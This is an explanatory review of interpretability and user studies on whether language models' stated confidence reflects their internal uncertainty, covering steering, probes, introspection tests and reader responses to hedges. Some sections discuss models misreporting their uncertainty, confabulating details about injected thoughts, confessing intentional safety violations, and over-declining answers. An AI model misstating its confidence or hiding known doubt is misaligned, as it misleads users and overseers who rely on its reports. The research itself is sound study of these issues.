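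## Confidence information inside the model and whether reports use it

A model can misreport its uncertainty because it lacks the right information, or because it has the information but doesn't use it in the report. Prompting and training experiments can't easily separate these cases because they compare only input and output text, so researchers have to examine the calculations in between.

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for that token. Through a mechanism called attention, a layer can also use the activations of earlier tokens, but not later ones. A probe uses activations to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers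 to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction, such as towards higher stated confidence. A probe can show that activations contain information, but only interventions such as patching and steering can show that the output depends on it.

### How a model produces a stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked when a model computes its stated confidence. It might evaluate its answer only once the prompt asks for a rating, or it might do so while processing the answer and reuse the result later. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. The prompt contained a question, the answer the model had given earlier, a line break, more than a hundred tokens of instructions about rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions,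 which come later.

The researchers steered the model using the difference between its activations for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon also changed the rating, but mostly in layers 30–35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. Confidence information therefore seems to be present at the line break before it appears at the colon.

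The patching experiment first replaced the answer's tokens with average values, so that the model could no longer evaluate the answer. The confidence rating fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence, which suggests that the line break holds some of the information the model needs for its rating.

The line-break activations might hold the answer itself rather than a judgement of it. To check, the researchers moved these activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and activations from a high-confidence answer raised the rating of a low-confidence one, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence did not cause these shifts.

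To trace how confidence information reaches the rating, the researchers stopped particular tokens from drawing on others and counted how often the rating changed. They used the original prompt and a much shorter one that asked for a number from 0 to 9. As a control, they stopped the final colon from drawing on the token after the line break.

| Blocked link | Prompt | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
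| From the question and answer to the final colon | Long and short | About 10%, the same as the control |
| From the line break to the final colon | Long | No more than the control |
| From the line break to the final colon | Short | Up to about 21%, in layers 30–36 |
| From the answer to the line break | Short | Up to about 20%, in layers 22–28 |

The results with the short prompt support the full sequence, in which the network gathers confidence information from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it for the rating. The effect is modest, since most ratings stayed the same even with this prompt. With the long prompt, Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travels through the instruction tokens. But the network could also evaluate the question and answer at those tokens, so the long-prompt results rule out a later evaluation less firmly than the paper concludes.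 The researchers describe storage and retrieval as the main route but allow for others.

They found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, the chain of thought also contained confidence information, so erasing it at the line break made little difference.

### What the stored judgement contains

The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question, separately from the process that generated the answer, and doesn't just report how probable the answer was. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38.0%. (Another analysis in the paper gives about 75% for the line break, so the exact share is unclear.) When the researchers intervened on the token just before the answer, whose activations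 determine the answer's first token, stated confidence did not change.

The model's stated confidence is based on a stored judgement that contains different information from the answer's token probabilities, but it was slightly worse at identifying errors. In the same experiments, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's average token probability.

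This also matters for faithful calibration because a model's token probabilities determine how often it would repeat an answer under sampling. If its stated confidence mostly reflects something else, there is no strong reason to expect it to match that frequency unless the model has been trained to make them agree.

### Components that raise the number

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that make stated confidence too high. They had two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They then replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one and measured how much the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed. For the cases where this preference fell sharply, they estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference.

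The components that mattered most were in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, nearly all were feed-forward blocks (which process each token separately) in layers 24–35 of 36. In Llama, two attention heads in the middle layers also had large effects. Mostly the same components mattered on PopQA, Natural Questions and MMLU. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 possible connections eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers on PopQA and Natural Questions.

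The researchers then steered the ten most important components away from high confidence while the models rated their answers. On PopQA, the expected calibration error fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for the small Qwen model, from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama, and from 0.647 to 0.068 for a larger model, Qwen2.5 7B. On MMLU, the error fell less, by 33% for the small Qwen model and 57% for Llama.

Platt scaling is a much simpler way to correct the numbers. It fits a curve on questions with known answers, then uses that curve to convert stated confidence into a better-calibrated number. It doesn't change the network, and it had a lower calibration error than steering in all four comparisons.

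| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Natural Questions | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Natural Questions | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Zhao and colleagues say they aimed to explain overconfidence, not to beat existing corrections. The steering results support their claim that these components affect the number. But some of the improvement probably comes from lowering confidence for right and wrong answers alike. For Llama on PopQA, the steering strength with the lowest calibration error had a worse Brier score than a slightly weaker setting (0.161 against 0.146). The Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the stronger setting probably made that separation worse.

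The components don't seem to detect whether an answer is true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen wrongly answered "architect". The researchers replaced such answers with the correct one ("politician"), a plausible wrong one ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). On average, all three replacements reduced the preference for high numbers by similar amounts (8.5, 7.7 and 8.7 points on their scale). They conclude that the model's confidence is tied to its own answer rather than to the truth.

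That could be a fault, or it could be what a faithful report requires. If Qwen would answer "architect" nearly every time, it should state high confidence in "architect" and low confidence in all three replacements, including the true one. The results show poor factual calibration, but the researchers didn't sample the models repeatedly, so they couldn't assess faithful calibration.

These findings are compatible with the model storing a judgement earlier in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues changed activations only at the last token before the rating, which is where Gemma appears to retrieve its stored judgement. A model could retrieve a useful judgement at that token, and later components could still raise the rating. No one has yet tested both mechanisms in the same model.

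### Why a judgement of one answer is not a list

These results suggest one explanation for why models fail to summarise the answers they would give, although neither study examined self-summaries.

The judgement Kumaran and colleagues found is about an answer already in the text. After the model writes "It opened in 1887", the activations at the line break might indicate that the year is doubtful, perhaps precisely enough to support "about 70%". But doubt about 1887 doesn't identify 1878 or 1892 as the alternatives. The model would have to come up with those years before it could judge them in the same way.

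Just before the answer, the model computes something closer to a list of possible answers, because its next-token probabilities cover tokens that begin other answers. But interventions at that position had no effect on stated confidence. The list is also only partial, because answers such as 1887 and 1878 may start with the same token, in which case the model separates them only after it has written part of the year.

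This would explain why models do well when their sampled answers are in the prompt, since they don't have to generate the alternatives while reporting. It would also explain why reinforcement learning can teach a model to state a suitable confidence without teaching it to name the other answers. However, a model may use a different mechanism when it writes a list, and poor training examples could account for some of the failures. One test would be to swap activations between questions while a model writes a self-summary, and see whether the alternatives change or only the stated confidence does.

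### Whether models know more about themselves than outsiders do

A model's stored judgement may reflect only how hard a question looks, which other models could judge equally well. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. They usually test whether the model predicts its own behaviour better than such an observer does.

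Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a strict definition of introspection, under which a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than any outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a weaker standard to showing a patient a thermometer reading and asking whether they have a fever. The patient can answer correctly, but so can anyone else who sees the reading.

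They applied the test to sampling temperature, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature was. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

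This is a clear failure, but it is weak evidence about whether models can report their confidence. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network never receives the setting. At best, it could detect that the text contains tokens to which it had assigned low probability. Uncertainty about an answer is different because it comes from the network's own calculations.

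Binder and colleagues got a more positive result by fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) summarises the finding as a model predicting its own behaviour better than another model with the same information did. It adds that the model might do this by simulating the calculation it would use to answer, without representing any facts about itself. Such a simulation would be enough for reporting uncertainty if it covered all the likely answers. But the advantage in self-prediction often appeared only in simple settings and didn't reliably carry over to unfamiliar tasks, according to *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026).

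Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from the question before any answer was generated. Some probes used the model's own activations, and others used those of a different model reading the same question. The three main models were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

Across all questions, a model's own activations had little or no advantage over other models' activations in predicting whether it would answer correctly. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so signs that one would succeed also helped predict whether the others would. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, which appeared in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics questions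 where the models differed in this way, there was still no advantage.

This is evidence that networks contain some private information about which facts they can recall. The size of the advantage is hard to interpret, though, because selecting questions where one model succeeds and the other fails puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On those questions, any signal that the outside model will succeed implies that the other model will fail. The study also tested only whether probes can extract this information, not whether models can report it.

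### Testing what models can say or do

Zeng and colleagues came closer to testing models' reports. In one task, they gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice questions about social bias and asked each model to name its second most likely answer or estimate the gap in probability between its top two. They then compared these reports with the models' actual probabilities.

The paper gives each model's average score with and without this task, and those averages imply that all seven models did worse on the task than a simple rule that ignores the individual question. They fell short by about 0.02 to 0.33, on a scale where 0 means no better than the rule. The smallest differences could be noise. Some errors may also matter little in practice, because when one option has nearly all the probability, the order of the others hardly affects the model's answer. Still, naming the runner-up is a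 small part of writing a self-summary, and these models couldn't do it reliably even when given all the options.

Zeng and colleagues also trained models to predict how often a change to a prompt would change an answer. Training helped, but a model wasn't consistently the best predictor of its own behaviour. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model did. When the researchers compared Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, however, they found that models had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. General ability may therefore matter at least as much as any inside information a model has about itself.

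Another approach is to test whether a model acts on its uncertainty, without asking for a self-report. In the delegation game described in *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate. It has already seen how often the teammate is right, and its goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. A model that can predict which questions it will get wrong should pass those on.

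In a multiple-choice science test, eight of the 11 models did better than chance on the questions they chose to answer rather than delegate, but only two did on short factual questions. The format explains part of the difference, since several more models succeeded when the factual questions had answer options. Some models also delegated too much or too little, which can hide an ability to recognise their errors. The report therefore calculated how closely a model's choice to answer matched whether it had got the same question right in an earlier test. The highest score was 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

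Some of that came from visible features such as question length. After the analysis controlled for several such features, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, still showed a significant relationship on all four datasets. These models seem to use some signal of their own uncertainty, but the game has no outside predictor for comparison, so it can't establish privileged access.

A second game tested whether a model can work out what answer it would have given. The researchers told the model that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without showing that answer, and asked for a different one. After allowing for answers that would have changed anyway because the prompt was different, even the best models switched only about a quarter as often as they should have.

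When the four models whose probabilities were available switched answers, they often chose the option they had originally ranked second. They did so 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, compared with the 33% expected from picking randomly among the other three options. Models can therefore move to a likely alternative when the options are visible, but this doesn't show that they could name it unaided.

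### Detecting changes to their own activations

Experiments that directly change a model's internal states provide the strongest evidence that those states can affect its self-reports. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a form of steering called concept injection. For example, he recorded a Claude model's activations while it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activations for ordinary text, and added the difference to its activations in a new conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed one.

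Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 both detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may make up other details, such as how the injected thought feels.

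In a related experiment, he put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called it an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its own behaviour therefore depended on earlier activations as well as the visible text.

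Singh and colleagues argue that such experiments don't yet show that a model monitors its internal states. A model that detects an injection might just be reacting to something unusual. To separate these explanations, they added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often detected real injections into their activations, with few false alarms in ordinary trials. But they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers gave them separate options for a changed prompt and changed activations, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. Llama mostly chose the injection option, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

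The researchers couldn't run this test on the Claude models because they had no access to the models' activations. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it. They also set a demanding standard, which requires a model to represent facts about its own representations and not merely respond to them. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold, which would not meet this standard.

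An honest report of uncertainty doesn't need to meet that standard. If a simple mechanism of this kind made a model write "70%" whenever it would give the same answer seven times out of ten, the report would be just as useful. The lack of specificity is more relevant here, because a model that detects something unusual but misidentifies its cause is like one that detects its uncertainty but can't name the other possible answers.

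Singh and colleagues also re-examined studies in which models learned to predict labels calculated from their activations. They found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When they removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. A model's success at predicting such labels is therefore weak evidence that it has access to its activations, because it may be able to infer the labels from the input.

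### Reading confidence from activations

If useful information about confidence doesn't reach the model's text, a provider could read it with a probe and show the result next to the answer. This takes far less computation than sampling the model repeatedly, and it doesn't depend on the model's text expressing confidence with the right word or number. Kumaran and colleagues could predict correctness from activations at many positions, including some where steering had no effect on stated confidence, so a probe can use information that may not affect the model's own report.

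However, much of that information may be about the question rather than the model. Ashuach and colleagues also tested probes on a separate text-embedding model, which turns text into numbers but never answers questions. These did nearly as well as probes on the answering model on the full factual datasets, and equally well on mathematics. Such a probe can still warn users about hard questions, but it will help less when a question looks easy and the model has learned the wrong answer. Chi and colleagues, cited by Ashuach and colleagues, found that a model's activations look the same when it answers correctly and when it makes an error by retrieving wrong knowledge.

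Training these probes requires questions with known answers, and a probe fitted to one model's activations can't simply be reused on another model. Reading the activations also requires access to the network, so users of a closed model depend on the provider for that access.

The probes in these studies predicted correctness or the model's stated confidence. To get probes that report intrinsic confidence, researchers would need to train them on how often the model repeats each answer. Even then, a probe would output a single number, without identifying the other answers.

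## Consequences for honesty and for the people who rely on the answers

A model can be honest about its uncertainty and still be wrong, as when it confidently states a wrong date that it gives every time. It can also give the right date while misreporting its uncertainty. If it dates the invented lighthouse to 1887 in seven samples and to 1878 in three, then writing "It certainly opened in 1878" misrepresents its own answers, even if 1878 is correct.

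Most readers want to know whether an answer is true, so a model's honesty about how consistent its answers are helps them only as far as that consistency tracks accuracy. Kirchhof and colleagues expect larger models to fit their training data increasingly well, which would make faithful summaries of their answers better guides to the truth. Post-training may work against this, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that consistency reliably matched accuracy only in base models.

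### Inability and deception

A model can give a misleading report without lying. It may lack the information, or the information may be in its activations but not affect the text. To call a report deceptive, researchers would need evidence that the model can give an accurate report and gives a different one when that serves some goal. The SelfReflect experiments don't provide this evidence. The prompts asked for the main possible answers, and the models had no apparent reason to invent others.

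Ordinary overconfidence is harder to classify as honest or dishonest. Training that rewards correct answers and ignores confidence can produce a model that writes "95%" regardless of what its activations indicate. The number is misleading, but the model could be writing it out of learned habit as easily as out of an intent to deceive.

In OpenAI's 2025 work on confessions, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to follow an answer with a separate account of where they had broken their instructions. Yona and colleagues say the models learned to confess to intentional safety violations, but this ability didn't transfer to hallucinations. They attribute the difference to what the network represents. A model that states a wrong year may contain no sign that the year is wrong, in which case training it to be honest can't make it report the error.

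That explanation is plausible, but the result may also depend on what the models had to confess. To confess a hallucination, a model has to report that its answer is false, which is a claim about the world. A model might more easily learn to report that it would give other years if asked the same question again, and the reinforcement learning results suggest that training can teach something close to that.

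### Why an unfaithful list can mislead more than a bare answer

Unlike "It opened in 1887", the answer "Most likely 1887, but possibly 1901 or 1910" gives the reader other years to check and, by leaving out 1878, implies that 1878 can be ignored. If the model's samples contain 1878 but never 1901 or 1910, the reader will search parish records for two years that the model never gives and skip the alternative that it does give. For 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summary included such unsupported alternatives, naming several answers although its samples agreed.

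Readers may also take a tidy list of options as a sign that the system has searched for answers and checked them. One of the eight people interviewed about chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) drew a similar conclusion from high confidence, taking it to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer.

On the other hand, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) found that people rely on plain answers even more than on ones that express certainty, so readers don't treat a bare answer as neutral. The SelfReflect results also suggested that an unfaithful list can be useful as a set of leads. Whether such a list does more good than harm probably depends on whether readers check it, and none of the reader studies discussed here compared lists with bare answers.

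### The cost of declining to answer

A developer could avoid the problem by having the model decline whenever it is unsure. Yona and colleagues argue that this costs too much, because no available confidence score separates wrong answers cleanly from right ones. In their simulation, where the AUROC is 0.71, this is what happens with 1,000 questions if the developer wants wrong answers to no more than 5% of them:

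| | Model answers everything | Model declines when confidence is low |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 750 | 360 |
| Wrong answers given | 250 | 50 |
| Questions declined | 0 | 590 |

The threshold has to remove 200 of the 250 wrong answers. Many right answers have equally low scores, so it also removes 390 of the 750 right ones, or 52%.

The 5% here is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. Of the 410 answers it still gives, 50 are wrong, which is 12%. To bring errors down to 5% of the answers given, the model would have to discard far more of its right answers, about 97% with the simulation's score distributions. That figure depends heavily on the shape of the distributions at the highest scores, which the researchers matched only roughly to real data.

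Better discrimination would reduce the loss of right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the usual range, meeting the 5% target in the table would still mean losing about 28% of right answers, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues write that no reported method for knowledge-intensive questions comes close to that level. Cao and colleagues reached 0.940, but on TriviaQA, whose questions are easier than the ones about obscure facts that Yona and colleagues have in mind. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of such harder questions, most frontier models rarely decline to answer and make many errors, while the models that make fewer errors decline far more often.

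Yona and colleagues propose that models hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them. If a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and 60 are right, it can avoid the 40 errors only by withholding all 100, because they all have the same confidence. A model that hedges faithfully can give all 100 and mark each one as doubtful. Yona and colleagues would reserve "hallucination" for confident errors and treat a suitably hedged mistake as a hypothesis for the reader to consider.

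The new definition doesn't remove any errors. A hedging model still gives 250 wrong answers to the 1,000 questions, and a reader who doesn't check the answers can separate right from wrong no better than the model's score does. But readers can choose their own threshold. A 60% threshold is acceptable for settling a bet but not for working out a dose. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that people act differently on the same hedge because their tolerance for risk differs. The case for hedging is therefore strongest where checking is easy, and weakest where readers can't or won't check.

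### Whether an internal target is an easy one

Yona and colleagues consider faithful reporting feasible because the target is the model's own internal uncertainty. This is an advantage for training, because researchers can measure that uncertainty for any question by sampling the model's answers, without an answer key.

The experiments support only a limited version of the claim that a model can report the target in a single response. Reinforcement learning taught small models to state a number that roughly tracked their consistency, but a model trained to list its alternatives failed to do so on new questions.

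A model that reported its uncertainty faithfully would flag the errors it makes only some of the time, but it would still state with confidence any error it repeats every time. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* shows how serious confident errors can be. Three older models explained radiology findings and rated their own confidence out of ten. The rating was at least 8 for 61.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety-critical errors, 93.8% of GPT-4o mini's and 100% of Grok's. The self-ratings don't reveal how many of these errors the models would repeat every time.

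### How readers respond to hedges and percentages

Readers tend to start out trusting models' answers too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' own confidence with the confidence people had in the answers after reading the models' standard explanations. People's confidence was much worse calibrated than the models', and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

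Wording can change how much people rely on an answer, but the effect varies by language. For each of three languages, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people who spoke both that language and English. Participants saw hard trivia questions with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. When the opening expressed certainty, they relied on it 65% of the time on average. The rate was 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. People also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedges more in Japanese, but this may not protect its Japanese users better, because they give those hedges less weight.

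Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on confidence indicators. The 5,151 participants, all American adults who use AI at least monthly, each saw a screenshot of one chatbot exchange about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and depending on the group, it came with no indicator, a high or low confidence label (in one of two designs), a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing more or less confidence.

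People who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The indicators therefore affected people's judgements about as little as actual correctness did. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. But high and low confidence appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so the experiment doesn't show whether accurate indicators would help.

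*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests how accurate a hedge has to be. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, places it on a board the person can't see. The researchers showed 210 people in the UK recorded moves, about 36% of which were correct, and asked what they would do next. Each person saw one version of the AI's messages.

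| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board itself | 65% | 30% |

The researchers used the correct answers to place the ideal hedges, which covered about half of the wrong moves. People who saw these hedges did about as well as people who could see the board. For the realistic version, the model assigned a probability to every piece, and the researchers added a hedge when those probabilities were widely spread. Of these 42 hedges, 29 (69%) fell on wrong moves, hardly better than the 64% expected from random placement. When a hedge fell on a right move, acceptance dropped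 from 87% to 49%.

If accepting a right move and not accepting a wrong one both count as good decisions, people decided well about 56% of the time with descriptions alone, 67% with the ideal hedges and 54% with the model's own. Poelitz and colleagues warn that poorly targeted hedges can do more harm than good. The two-point drop from descriptions alone to the model's own hedges is too small to show overall harm, but those hedges brought no visible benefit either.

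*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024). When the model hedged in the first person, people trusted its answers less and were less inclined to follow them, but they got more questions right themselves. Poelitz and colleagues say the same experiment found no gain in accuracy, so it is better to consult the original than to rely on either summary.

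People can also learn to correct for misleading percentages. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants used an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right, with immediate feedback over 50 trials. When the AI was overconfident, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When it was underconfident, their accuracy rose from 62% to 88%. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

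This is encouraging for calibration but not for discrimination. In the experiment, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, calculated from the design. Language models mostly reach 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions, and practice can't give readers information that the confidence number doesn't contain. Chatbot users also seldom find out immediately whether an answer was right.

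Readers also disagree about what percentages mean. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during one interview. None of these meanings matches intrinsic confidence, which is how often the model would repeat its answer. A provider that shows intrinsic confidence would therefore have to explain it, or readers could take a faithful "100% confident" as a promise that the answer is right.

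### Whether users want decisive answers

A developer might object that people prefer decisive answers, and that a model which keeps hedging will seem incompetent. There is some support for this. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models sound overconfident partly because the people whose preferences guide training favour responses that sound certain. *Why Bother Me Again?* also hypothesises that people with a strong need for firm answers will prefer a model that hides its uncertainty.

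Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal covers factual questions, not creative work, and that a model can hedge only part of an answer. It can flag one date in a biography or one line of code and state the rest plainly. People's stated preferences are consistent with this. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health questions, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for role-play and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways respondents checked its answers.

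People may also trust a provider less after confident errors. In the large experiment, average trust fell by 0.57 points after people learned whether a high-confidence answer was right, and by 0.41 points for low-confidence answers. Part of this difference may reflect higher initial trust in the high-confidence answers. The reply to the objection is therefore reasonable for medical or legal questions, where people want to know about doubt, but it doesn't show that users would switch to a model that hedges well from one that doesn't.

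### Agents that must decide when to search or ask

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as searching the web or editing files. Yona and colleagues argue that an agent needs a sense of its own uncertainty more than a chatbot does, even though it can look things up. Without that sense, the agent can't tell when its knowledge is enough, so it searches for facts it already has or fails to search for ones it lacks. It also can't judge how much weight to give a web page that contradicts its answer. The surrounding software then has to make these choices by crude rules, such as always searching for certain types of question.

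Tests that grade only the final answer can hide a model's poor decisions about when to search, because a successful search makes up for them. Yona and colleagues recommend penalising those decisions even when the answer is right.

What the agent should do next also depends on why it is unsure. If two lighthouses share a name, it should ask the user which one they mean, but if it has learned the date poorly, it should search. A 60% confidence score alone doesn't show which is needed. A faithful self-summary would help more, and Kirchhof and colleagues suggest giving it back to the model to generate a follow-up question. An unfaithful summary would lead the agent to investigate 1901 and 1910.

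Some recent models rarely asked for clarification in the puzzle task. When given images of the board, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 chose when to ask better than chance. It asked on 22.3% of the turns where the AI in the original recordings had chosen the wrong piece, and on 11.1% of those where that AI had chosen correctly.

The models spread their stated probabilities more widely as the descriptions in their instructions became vaguer. The entropy of those probabilities, which measures the spread, rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats, roughly the difference between an even spread over four pieces and one over sixteen. Errors rose from 0% to 77% over the same range.

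Adding similar-looking pieces to the board raised errors from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the stated uncertainty. On many turns, the probability peak moved to one of these pieces and stayed nearly as high, rather than spreading across them. An agent that asks only when its uncertainty is high would therefore fail to ask in many cases where one question would have prevented the mistake.

### What developers ask of their models

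OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules of the 2025 version. The rules on expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions when appropriate are guidelines, the kind of default that is easiest to override. The rules against lying and factual errors have more authority. A user who asks for short, decisive answers can therefore reasonably expect fewer hedges, but the request does not permit the model to lie.

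Rules about honesty can leave open whether a model lies when it is unsure of an answer and gives it without saying so. "It opened in 1887" may be the answer the model gives most often, and therefore a sincere one, but still mislead the reader about how sure the model is.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec, whose defaults cover honesty and factuality. A grader who sees one response can check whether it contains a hedge, but would have to sample the same question many times to check whether the hedge matches the model's uncertainty. Developers' public reports seldom include calibration results, so they give outsiders little help with this.
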